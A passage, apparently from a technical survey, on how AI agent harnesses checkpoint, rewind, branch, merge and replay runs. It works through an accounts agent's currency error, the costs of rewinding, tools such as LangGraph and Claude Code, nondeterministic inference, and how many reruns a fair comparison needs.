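Assume the accounts agent's instructions and tool descriptions take 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, of which the model writes 200. (At roughly four characters per token, 1,000 tokens is the 4 KB per step used earlier.) The restored context is then 21,000 tokens long. Rerunning steps 12 to 48 takes 37 model calls. Because each call includes the whole conversation up to that point, their inputs total about 1.44 million tokens, but after the first call only 36,000 of those tokens are new.

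The table uses current standard prices from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, with the shortest cache lifetime. The last column excludes the cost of the restored context in the first call, which is listed separately in the two columns before it.

| Model | Price per million tokens: input / cached input / output | Restored context, still cached | Restored context, cache expired | Steps 12 to 48 again |
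|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $0.20 / $40 | $0.004 | $0.21 | $0.93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $0.20 / $20 | $0.004 | $0.11 | $0.61 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $0.40 / $40 | $0.008 | $0.21 | $1.21 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $0.10 / $10 | $0.002 | $0.05 | $0.30 |

With Claude Fable 5.2, the whole rewind costs about $0.94 if the context is still cached and $1.14 if the cache has expired. With no caching at all, even during the new steps, it would cost about $11.84. Most of the expense is in redoing the work, and a harness that repeatedly breaks the cache during the new steps adds far more to the bill than a cache that has expired before the rewind starts.

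At 2.7 seconds per model reply, the 37 calls would take about 100 seconds, plus the time to run the tools. Sreenivasa found that each extra output token added about 19 milliseconds to the wait, while input length made no measurable difference between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. Those agents typically wrote only about 100 tokens per step, so a model that reasons at length before each action would take longer and cost more.

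Restarting the task would repeat the first eleven steps, which take about 30 seconds and cost about 30 cents with Claude Fable 5.2, so rewinding saves little on such a short run. Rewinding helps more when the error comes late in a long run, or when the steps before the error include something the agent should not do twice, such as sending a message.

### Redoing work is not repeating it

These estimates assume that the second attempt resembles the first, but re-execution can come out differently, as LangChain warns users of LangGraph.

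In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much time a checkpoint saves when an agent has to redo work. They ran a coding agent on 12 tasks, simulated a failure at a chosen step, and let the agent recover either from a checkpoint just before that step or from the state one step earlier. On the ten tasks where the recovered agents passed the tests, the first checkpoint of a run protected steps that had originally taken 156.5 seconds, and it saved 100 seconds and about 389,000 tokens of repeated work. A second checkpoint, one step later, protected 41.8 seconds of work and saved nothing measurable. A classical rule for spacing checkpoints, published by John Young in 1974, assumes that a checkpoint saves about as much time as the work it protects took. That holds for a program that repeats the same calculation, but an agent may find a shorter or longer way to do the work the second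 time.

Akewar and Ranjan recommend taking one checkpoint early and not spending effort choosing later ones until a task is known to have several steps that take a lot of work. Their runs had only three or four steps, with about 74 per cent of the work in the first, so the advice may not apply to a run of 48 steps. They also simulated crashes, after which the newest checkpoint is the right one. If an error goes unnoticed, the right checkpoint is the last one before the error, and the harness can't know in advance which that will be. With a single checkpoint after step 1, the accounts agent would lose ten good steps.

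An event log avoids this problem for the conversation, since the harness can replay the log up to any event, whether or not it took a snapshot there. Restoring files requires saved copies unless the log holds every change to them. *Planarian* (2026) reports that saving file changes after every tool call adds about 1 per cent to running time, compared with 20 per cent for full copies of the environment.

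### Retention limits how late an error can be found

A harness can rewind past an error only if it still has records from before the error when someone discovers the problem. Suppose the accounts agent's harness keeps only the latest 20 checkpoints, one per step, and no log. At step 48, its oldest checkpoint is from step 29, and all 20 contain the wrong currency. If the harness instead deletes everything after 30 days, it can't undo an error that an auditor finds 31 days later. Errors in long-term memory are especially likely to outlast such limits, because a mistaken entry such as "this supplier bills in US dollars" may do no visible harm until another session uses it months later.

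LangGraph sets no default limit on its checkpoint history, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), so the history stays until someone deletes it. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent runtime that keeps its full log on disk but by default loads only the last 30 days into memory at startup, so older errors take longer to look up.

Keeping everything can become expensive. Yu and colleagues examined a working system for supply-chain price quotes that had accumulated about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 rounds of use. By the formulas above, a company that runs 1,000 tasks of 500 steps every day would produce about 730 GB of logs in a year, or about 183 TB if it stored a full snapshot at every step.

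Because the harness can recompute a snapshot from the log but can't regenerate the log itself, it seems sensible to delete old snapshots long before the log. If checkpoints share stored data, the harness can delete a piece only when no remaining checkpoint refers to it. For checkpoints that store only changes, LangChain advises developers either to keep every change back to the nearest full snapshot or to write a new full snapshot before deleting anything older.

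If a team must shorten the log itself, the harness should first take a snapshot at the cut, which becomes the earliest state it can restore. A cut at step 25 would leave the accounts agent with a snapshot that loads correctly and has the contract in US dollars.

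## Rewinding and branching in current tools

Retention rules delete the oldest entries in a log. Some tools also delete the newest entries whenever a user rewinds, so the rewind can't be undone.

### Moving the pointer or cutting the log

A harness that keeps everything stores a pointer to the current event. To rewind the accounts agent, it moves the pointer back to event 23, and the new events form a branch from there:

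```
events 1–23 ──┬── 24–97      old steps 12 to 48, kept
              │
              └── 99, 100 …  new step 12 onwards   <- current
```

(Event 98 is the record of the rewind.) A harness can instead cut the log after event 23 and write the new events where the old ones were:

```
before:  events 1–23 ── 24–97                          <- current
cut:     events 1–23                                   <- current
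after:   events 1–23 ── 24, 25 …  new step 12 onwards  <- current
```

Either way, the model receives the same context, c₁₂, for its next call. Cutting saves space and keeps the history a simple list, but it also removes event 62, the decision to email the supplier. When the agent next reaches that point in the task, it will write to the supplier as if for the first time, and the log will have no record that an earlier email gave a different total. The cut is also permanent, so step 18 can't be recovered if it turns out to have been useful.

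Both methods are in use. IBM's coding tool Bob has a "Restore files & task" option that removes all later messages. Bob asks for confirmation first because the user can't undo the removal. In LangChain's server for LangGraph agents, a developer chooses what happens when a user sends a new message while the agent is still working. The "rollback" option deletes the interrupted run from the database, according to LangChain's *Rollback Concurrent*. LangChain says that cancelling a run with the "interrupt" action keeps the run and its checkpoints, so a developer can still return to a checkpoint. Users therefore can't tell from the word "rollback" whether the old steps will be kept.

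### LangGraph

LangGraph runs an agent as a graph of nodes, such as one that calls the model and one that runs tools. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each *super-step*, a round in which every scheduled node runs, possibly in parallel.

To rewind, a developer first has to find the right checkpoint. LangGraph lists the newest checkpoints first, and the developer can filter them by super-step number, by the node due to run next, or by whether they came from user input, a normal step or a manual edit. If the accounts agent alternates between a model node and a tool node, each of its steps takes two super-steps. The checkpoint after step 11 is therefore number 22, and the model node is due next. Filtering only by the next node would return the checkpoint after step 48 first, since the model node is due to run there too.

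After a rewind, the history contains more than one branch. It lists the first checkpoint of the new branch next to the last one from the old branch, although the new branch continues from step 11. LangChain therefore tells developers to follow each checkpoint's link to its parent instead of reading the list in order.

The developer then runs the graph from the chosen checkpoint with no new input. LangGraph uses the saved results of the nodes before the checkpoint and re-executes the later ones. LangChain calls this "replay". LangGraph also pauses again for human approval. If a manager approved the supplier email the first time, they will have to approve the new one on the new branch, which is useful because it will have a different total.

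A developer can also change the state before resuming, for example by adding a message to c₁₂ that points out the clause about Canadian dollars. The `update_state` function saves the edited state as a new checkpoint and leaves the original history unchanged. However, LangGraph treats the edit like a node's output, so if a node's output normally adds to a list, the edit does too. If the developer went back only to the end of step 12 and tried to correct the currency note in such a list, the agent would have two notes, one for each currency. Going back to the end of step 11 avoids this because the list has no currency note at that point.

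LangGraph can return only to the end of a super-step. It also saves the output of individual nodes within a super-step, but uses it only to recover from crashes. Rewinding is more restricted for subgraphs, which are smaller graphs that run as a single node of a larger one, because LangGraph saves one checkpoint for a whole subgraph by default. If a contract-review subgraph had carried out steps 10 to 15, the developer would have to go back to the end of step 9 and repeat two good steps, unless the subgraph had its own checkpointer.

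### Claude Code

Anthropic's *Checkpointing*, as of October 2026, describes a coarser system for Claude Code, which creates a checkpoint at each user prompt that starts a turn. The accounts agent received one request and then worked for 48 steps, so its only checkpoint would be from before step 1, and rewinding to it would discard the eleven good steps. A second user prompt after the agent opened the contract would have created a checkpoint much closer to the error.

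Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one, though users can extend this period. Once the snapshots are deleted, restoring the files can fail with the message "No files were restored".

The rewind menu lists the user's earlier prompts and offers these choices:

| Choice | Conversation | Files |
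|---|---|---|
| Restore code and conversation | Returns to the chosen prompt | Return to the chosen prompt |
| Restore conversation | Returns to the chosen prompt | Stay as they are |
| Restore code | Stays as it is | Return to the chosen prompt |
| Summarize from here | A summary replaces the later messages | Stay as they are |
| Summarize up to here | A summary replaces the earlier messages | Stay as they are |

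Restoring only the code leaves the failed attempt in the conversation, where the model can still use it, but the conversation then no longer matches the files. The same mismatch can arise by accident, because Claude Code saves a rewound conversation only when the user sends the next prompt. If the user exits before then, the old messages come back when the session resumes, but the files stay restored. Anthropic recommends the `/branch` command for trying another approach while keeping the original session intact.

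Claude Code mainly tracks changes that the model makes with the file-editing tools. If the accounts agent had created its spreadsheet with a command-line script, a rewind would leave the spreadsheet in place. But once the model has edited a file with the editing tools, a rewind also undoes later command-line changes to that file. Claude Code usually misses edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), manual edits by the user, and edits by other sessions running at the same time. Anthropic recommends using Git for these. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint created while a user works with Replit's agent includes the project's files, the conversation and any connected databases. This broader coverage is easier to provide when a company hosts the whole development environment than when a tool runs on the user's own computer.

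### Branches that the agent manages

In LangGraph and Claude Code, a person usually decides when to go back. Some research systems let the agent decide. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Git Context Controller*, a paper first released in August 2025, give the model four commands for managing its own history:

- COMMIT saves a milestone. The model writes a summary of the branch so far and a detailed account of what it has done since the last commit, and the system makes a Git commit of the files.
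- BRANCH starts a separate line of work, with its own log and a stated purpose.
- MERGE combines the summaries of two branches into one, joins their logs with labels showing where each entry came from, and updates a shared plan.
- CONTEXT retrieves earlier material, from the overall plan down to individual log entries.

Each summary builds on the last, so if the accounts agent committed its work at step 15, later summaries could repeat the wrong currency. The contract text would still be in the detailed log, but the agent would look there only if it suspected a problem.

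Wu and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, they added the parts in stages:

| Parts in use | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Shared plan and COMMIT | 69.1% |
| Plus detailed logs and CONTEXT | 75.3% |
| Plus notes on the project's structure | 77.8% |
| Plus BRANCH and MERGE | 80.2% |

The largest gain came from keeping detailed logs and letting the model read them. Branching and merging added 2.4 percentage points, or 12 bugs, which could be partly chance. The full system also made about 111 tool calls per task, compared with 48 for a plain agent loop using the same model. The experiment doesn't show how often the agent used a branch to recover from its own mistakes.

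*GitHarness* (2026) saves a version of the work after each successful turn, together with the user's requirements at that point. When the user gives new feedback, one agent decides whether to continue from the latest version, go back to an earlier one or start a branch, and another agent makes the changes. Excluding failed runs would not have stopped the accounts agent's error, because every step in its run finished normally.

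*AgentGit* adds commit, revert and branch operations to LangGraph. Li, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGit*, calculate how much work this saves when someone wants to try every combination of options in a workflow. If step i has xᵢ options, there are x₁x₂…xₙ combinations. Running each one from the start takes

n · x₁x₂…xₙ steps.

With checkpoints, the combinations share their early steps, so the total is

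x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…xₙ steps.

For a four-step workflow with one option at the first step and two at each of the others, this reduces the total from 32 steps to 15. If each of n steps has α options, the saving approaches a factor of n(α − 1)/α as n grows. The formula weights every step equally, regardless of the resources it uses. It also describes a search through many alternatives, where the potential saving is far larger than in fixing one error.

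Li and colleagues tested AgentGit by comparing prompts for a workflow that finds paper abstracts and writes a report on them, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. AgentGit finished faster than plain LangGraph, AutoGen and Agno. It used far fewer tokens than AutoGen and Agno but only slightly fewer than LangGraph, which already had checkpoints. It was probably faster than LangGraph because it ran branches in parallel. Li and colleagues write that LangGraph deletes later results when it rewinds, which contradicts LangChain's current documentation. They didn't test recovery from errors or AgentGit's merge operation.

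### Why merging lines of reasoning is hard

Git merges text by comparing each branch with the version they both started from. If only one branch changed a line, Git keeps that change. It reports a conflict only where the branches made different changes in the same place.

Suppose the harness forks the accounts agent after step 11 to explore two plans. The company has C$100,000 in January, and the draft plan pays the supplier in monthly instalments. On one branch, the agent finds a discount for paying the full year's C$80,000 in January and changes the payment lines. On the other, it leaves the instalments alone and adds a C$50,000 equipment purchase in January. Each plan fits the budget on its own. Git would merge the two branches without reporting a conflict because they changed different lines, and the merged plan would have the company spend C$130,000 in January.

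The same thing happens with code. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent makes it faster by keeping copies of prices in memory, and has the existing update function delete a copy whenever its price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once directly in the database. Both changes work separately and merge cleanly. But after a bulk update changes a price from 100 to 80, the combined program can still return 100 from memory.

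To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues ran the same tests on each change alone and on the two together. The combined code failed in 97 per cent of 108 runs on tasks they built around deliberate changes to real functions in the web framework Django. Giving the agent a short, accurate description of the other change prevented the failure in 82 per cent of runs. Such a conflict appeared in only one of 834 runs based on pairs of changes that Django's developers had already accepted. Review had probably already made those changes compatible, so neither failure rate shows how often unreviewed branches conflict.

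*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three levels of conflict in code: the text doesn't merge, the merged program doesn't build, or it builds but behaves wrongly. Compilers and tests can catch many problems that a text merge misses, but an agent's notes and plans usually have no equivalent check.

Sometimes two acceptable plans can't be combined. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose policy allows two release plans. The normal plan requires approval before deployment, while the emergency plan deploys first and files a report afterwards. No merged workflow can keep both options open. If it lets the agent deploy first, the normal plan can only get its approval too late, and if it forbids deploying first, the emergency plan is impossible. Zheng and colleagues' program checks every permitted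 order of actions and rejects the merge with a proof. This requires someone to have written the policy and the possible actions in a formal language, which nobody has done for an ordinary agent's notes.

A model can read both branches and write a combined version, as in Git Context Controller, but the result varies from run to run. In *S-Bus* (2026), GPT-4o-mini merged each of 45 pairs of conflicting texts twice with the same prompt. For two-thirds of the pairs, the two merged versions shared less than 60 per cent of their distinct words. Newer models may be more consistent, but a harness that merges this way still has to log the merged text, like any other model output.

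Summaries can also omit the fact that would reveal a contradiction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 conflicting figures in the documents of 11 legal review tasks, such as two different revenue totals for the same year. They compared a single agent that read everything with a group of workers that read different documents and reported to a lead agent, which wrote the final report. The workers together found both figures in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the single agent. Yet their reports flagged the conflict in only 13 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent. When no single worker had read both figures, the rate was 10 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the single agent on the same cases. The workers had often left one of the figures out of their summaries. They were separate agents rather than branches of one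 agent, but merging branches through summaries carries the same risk.

Some methods avoid forcing two accounts into one. *MELD* (2026) describes a way to combine the memories of several agents that stores a contradiction as a contradiction, so that someone can resolve it later. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes a method in which the user picks individual messages from one branch to insert into another, rather than merging whole conversations. In 30 programming conversations with deliberate digressions, putting the digression on its own branch reduced the average context from 31 messages to 13 and raised a quality score by 2.5 per cent. These results mostly measure the benefit of keeping the digression out, rather than how well people choose what to bring back.

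### How rewinding fares in use

Most of these experiments took place under controlled conditions. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked for public evidence of what happens in real use. The study covered 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 other agent runtimes and 12 research prototypes. It graded each on eight recovery mechanisms, including resuming from a checkpoint, undoing the agent's own changes, asking a person for approval, and using logs to diagnose a problem. Where someone had described using a mechanism in a real run, the study recorded whether the run recovered.

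The study found such reports for 128 combinations of system and mechanism, all from the harnesses and runtimes. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial recovery and 45 described a failure. The other 10 were unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint fully recovered the run in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback did so in 1 of 15. The study found tests of the research prototypes but no reports of their real use.

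In several of the failures, the mechanism worked as designed but covered too little or too much. A user of the coding tool Aider ran `/undo` to remove a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In Kilo Code, another coding tool, a revert undid the main agent's edits but left those of its subagents, a gap that Claude Code's documentation also describes. Some sessions resumed without their settings, and others resumed only after the user manually deleted leftover lock files.

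These figures don't show how often rollback fails, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people mostly write when something breaks. Suppose rollback works 99 times out of 100, and users report one failure in ten but only one success in 10,000. About 9 per cent of the reports would then describe a success, which is more than the 1 in 15 that Hapuarachchi found. The figures are therefore consistent with rollback that almost always works as well as rollback that often fails.

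Comparing the mechanisms with each other avoids only part of this problem. Logs did best, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures. But a user who diagnoses a fault from a log is likely to mention the log when reporting the fault, so successes with logs are more likely to be reported publicly than successful rollbacks. The grading also adds some uncertainty. Two AI models graded separately and agreed on 298 of 400 grades, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final label, without a second human reviewer. The individual cases are stronger evidence than the totals, because they show specific ways a rewind can lose work or leave errors behind.

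*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on the memory and other lasting state of agents that keep information between sessions. It finds more work on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it, and describes rollback as the rarest capability. By contrast, 34 of the 38 harnesses and runtimes in Hapuarachchi's study at least document a way to undo the agent's changes.

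## Replaying a run when the model is not deterministic

To undo the currency error, the harness needs the accounts agent's exact context from before step 12. A harness without a log could try to recreate it by rerunning the first eleven steps, but the model can give different outputs for the same context. Suppose each step has a 98 per cent chance of repeating the agent's original choice. The chance that all eleven steps match is then 0.98¹¹, or about 0.80. For a run of 50 steps it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so almost two in three reruns would depart from the original. Some departures are harmless, but others change everything after them, for example if the agent opens last year's contract instead.

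### Why the same context gives different outputs

A model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running the model draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely one, which in theory makes the output repeatable.

Temperature zero isn't always available or desirable. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. With one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4 per cent of them at temperature 1 and 20.4 per cent at temperature zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at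 zero and at its usual setting.

Outputs vary even at temperature zero because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The 0.1 is lost to rounding in the addition, so the result is 0. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

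To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects how the GPU, the chip that does the calculations, divides up long sums, and therefore the order of the additions, so other users' traffic can change the answer. Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that a GPU gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data, although engineers had often blamed parallel parts of the chip for finishing in an unpredictable order.

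The Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Such splits happen when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. That variation disappeared when they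 used 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. The two models that didn't reason at length before answering varied by less than 2 points even at 16 bits.

An agent adds each output to its context, so one changed word can affect every later step. In Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs, attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable.

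The model itself can also change. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, tested hosted models under fixed names, but note that the builds and routing behind a name can change at any time. After a provider retires a model, its customers can no longer rerun anything on it. Tools can return different results too. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a run in which Wikipedia's service answered a call normally, then returned a "too many requests" error when they repeated it. The accounts agent's supplier might likewise have uploaded an amended contract since step 11.

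### Deterministic serving in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of the batch by writing *batch-invariant* kernels, small GPU programs that add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running models, have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent and recommended the mode mainly for debugging. The mode also lets users attach a seed to each request, so that random draws above temperature zero come out the same each time.

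Deterministic inference can slow other users' requests too. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found that one request needing determinism forced its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56 per cent. By November, the slowdown was much smaller in research systems. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that much of the remaining variation comes from the server choosing kernels according to the batch. Detent fixes those choices in advance. On two models running on four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang.

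Those modes also guarantee less than their names suggest. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' raw next-token scores bit by bit while varying how the server ran the computation. The scores matched every time with vLLM's mode on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four configurations of vLLM and SGLang had mismatches in every kind of test on Gemma 3 4B.

In one of these tests, the model wrote a response token by token, and a second copy then processed the same text in one pass. A server does much the same after a rewind if the cached values have expired, because it has to reprocess text the model wrote earlier. For three of the four Gemma configurations, the scores matched in at most 5 of 384 comparisons. A mismatch changes the output only if it alters the choice of token, but over a long run some mismatches probably will. Qin and colleagues built an engine with machine-checked proofs.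 It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes.

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). A company that runs its own model can keep the hardware and software fixed, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't.

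Even perfect determinism would not correct the accounts agent, because the model would misread the contract the same way every time it received c₁₂. Adding a warning to c₁₂ creates a new input, and the old run contains no output for it. Deterministic serving is useful for checking that a run happened as logged.

### Recording each result and serving it back

Most systems avoid the problem by storing what the model and tools returned. In Nakajima's ActiveGraph, a model call works like this:

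1. The agent's code builds a request from the instructions, messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format.
2. ActiveGraph puts the request in a standard form and computes its hash.
3. It calls the model and logs the response under that hash.
4. During a replay, the code builds the request again. If the hash matches, ActiveGraph returns the logged response and makes no call.

For tools, the key combines the tool's name with a hash of its arguments. The paper's sample request sets the temperature to zero and has a field marked "deterministic", but replay relies on neither because the response comes from the log.

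The hash matches only if the code builds exactly the same request. If the code put a new random identifier in every message, no hash would match. ActiveGraph's determinism contract therefore bans fresh identifiers, along with clock readings and random values. It also forbids the code from reading files or websites except through the framework's tools, and from depending on shared variables that change between calls.

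A key made from a tool's name and arguments also can't distinguish repeated calls. If the accounts agent reads its spreadsheet at step 21 and again at step 30, both calls have the same key, although the contents may have changed in between. *Chronicle*, a tool for testing agents against recorded runs (Chawla and Koul, 2026), numbers the calls, so the second call to a tool gets the second recorded result. Its replay stops with an error if the number of calls changes, but it can miss a change in their order. Luan and colleagues check both the position of each call and the content of the request.

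ActiveGraph has two replay modes. *Permissive* replay, the default, makes a new call when a request doesn't match a recorded one, and logs the result in a new run. *Strict* replay compares every new event with the recorded one and stops with an error at the first difference.

Suppose a developer adds "check every contract for a currency clause" to the accounts agent's instructions and then replays the run. The instructions are part of every request, so none of the 48 hashes match, and strict replay stops at the first model call. Permissive replay calls the model again at every step and produces an entirely new run, which may send the supplier another email. Permissive replay is therefore suitable for continuing with a changed agent, and strict replay is better for checking a record. A successful strict replay proves that the code rebuilds the same events from the stored responses but, as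 Nakajima acknowledges, not that the model would give those responses again.

A fork also reuses stored responses. If a developer changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, ActiveGraph copies the earlier events and rebuilds the state from their recorded results, so only steps 150 to 200 need new calls. It can then list the objects and links that differ between the two runs. Nakajima presents this as an honest way to find out what would have happened with the new setting. However, the list doesn't separate the effect of the setting from chance, since rerunning those 51 steps live with the old setting would also have produced differences.

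Nakajima demonstrates ActiveGraph with an investment review of three companies, which produced 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. All the responses came from recorded data, and two runs gave identical logs. This shows that the surrounding code is repeatable, but it doesn't test the system with a live model, and the paper reports no gain in task performance. ActiveGraph has no snapshots yet, so it replays even a very long log from the first event.

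### Durable-execution engines

*Durable-execution engines*, which let a long-running program continue after a crash, have used a similar method in business software for some time. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains the method with a program that takes a pizza order, looks up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill. The main program is a *workflow*, and tasks that involve the outside world, such as the distance lookup, are *activities*.

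If the machine crashes after the lookup, Temporal runs the workflow again from the beginning with the original order. When the code reaches the distance lookup, Temporal returns the recorded distance instead of repeating the lookup. After the last recorded event, the code runs normally.

The workflow has to request the same activities in the same order each time. Temporal illustrates this with a reporting program that waits four hours if a random number is 50 or more. The first run draws 84 and starts a timer. The replay draws 14 and skips the timer, so its next request doesn't match the history and the replay can't continue. By default, Temporal keeps retrying until someone fixes the code.

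A call to a language model can also vary in this way, so it belongs in an activity. For an agent, the harness's loop would be the workflow, and each model call or tool call would be an activity. The AI company Mistral has the same rule for clocks and random numbers in its own workflow product.

Changing the workflow's code during a run can also break that run's replay. Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* recommends running new code against old histories before releasing it, much like ActiveGraph's strict replay. Unlike ActiveGraph, Temporal also catches some problems before any replay, because its Python version blocks or replaces many calls that would give a different result each time.

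Like other crash recovery methods, this one restores a program to its state at the latest recorded event, including any errors. To rewind the accounts agent instead, the harness has to stop returning recorded results after step 11.

### Rebuilding state, explaining a decision and testing an alternative

How much a log has to contain, and whether the harness has to call the model again, depends on the purpose of the replay:

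| Purpose | What it requires | New model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the accounts agent's state after step 11 | Recorded outputs and tool results | None |
| Find out what the model had read when it wrote "US dollars" | The exact context, the output and the model version | None |
| Estimate how often the model misreads this contract | The exact context and the same model | Several |
| Find out whether a warning would have helped | The exact context, the same model and controlled tools | Many |

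The first two still work after the provider has retired the model. An investigator can see from the log that the currency clause was in the context at step 12, but not whether the mistake was a rare accident. To find that out, the investigator has to send c₁₂ to the model repeatedly and count the errors. Asking the model to explain its old decision would only produce a new output.

Names for replay modes can be misleading. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes an agent recorder whose "exact" mode reports whether the log has a seed for every model call and a fixed description of the software environment, but doesn't run anything. The mode that reruns the agent's command with stored responses is called "mocked".

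Some alternatives need no model calls. Suppose the company adds a check to its mail tool that blocks any email whose currency differs from the contract's. To see whether the check would have stopped the email at step 31, a tester can serve every recorded result up to that request and then run only the new tool, with real sending switched off. Chawla and Koul call this *cut-point replay*, and one of their six test cases is an invoice in the wrong currency. In all six, their tests rejected the faulty tool and accepted the corrected one. A replay that also took the tool's result from the recording rejected both, because the corrected code never ran. Chawla and Koul simulated the model and wrote the cases, corrections and tests together, so the results show that the method works as intended but don't measure how many real faults it would catch.

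Recorded responses stop being useful once the run diverges from the recording. If the new tool blocks the email, the model receives an error message, and its recorded reply, which followed a successful delivery, no longer fits. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how to handle calls that match no recorded response. The tester could end the run there, supply a simulated answer or let the agent continue live.

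### How many reruns a comparison needs

If the agent continues live, one re-execution is only one sample of what could have happened. Luan and colleagues repeated 536 failed runs at temperature zero. Complete reruns reproduced the original failure 68 per cent of the time, and replaying the recorded steps up to the failure before continuing live reproduced it 81 per cent of the time. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. So if a failed run succeeds after someone changes the instructions, the change may not be the cause.

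Suppose the model misreads the currency in 30 per cent of attempts from c₁₂. A single attempt with a warning would then come out right 70 per cent of the time even if the warning had no effect. A fair comparison needs n attempts without the warning and n with it. If the true error rates are p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one when there is none.

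| Error rate without the warning | Error rate with the warning | Attempts in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 17 |
| 30% | 10% | 59 |
| 30% | 20% | 291 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many attempts. This also applies to whole benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of all 500 tasks, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

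For the second row of the table, rerunning steps 12 to 48 in all 118 attempts would cost about $110 with Claude Fable 5.2, by the earlier estimates. But the tester only needs to see the note at step 12, which takes one call per attempt. A call that reads the cached context and writes 200 tokens costs about 1.2 cents, so the whole comparison costs less than $2. This cheaper test would miss any side effects later in the run, such as an agent that keeps stopping to ask about currencies.

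Reruns can also make the wrong step look like the cause of an error. If the tester restarts the accounts agent at step 5, the model also gets a new attempt at step 12, and the final plan will often be right, so step 5 appears to have caused the error. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) restarts the run from each step many times and picks the latest step at which a new attempt still clearly changes the outcome. For the accounts agent that would probably be step 12, since a restart at step 13 begins with the wrong note already in the context. Shah tested the method on small artificial examples with known causes, not on recorded failures of real agents.

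Choosing a good result takes far fewer runs than comparing two methods. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a task that involved improving a program for predicting flight delays. When they compared two combinations using only three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time. They estimated that a reliable comparison would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. But taking the best of three attempts, after discarding any that broke the task's rules, reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

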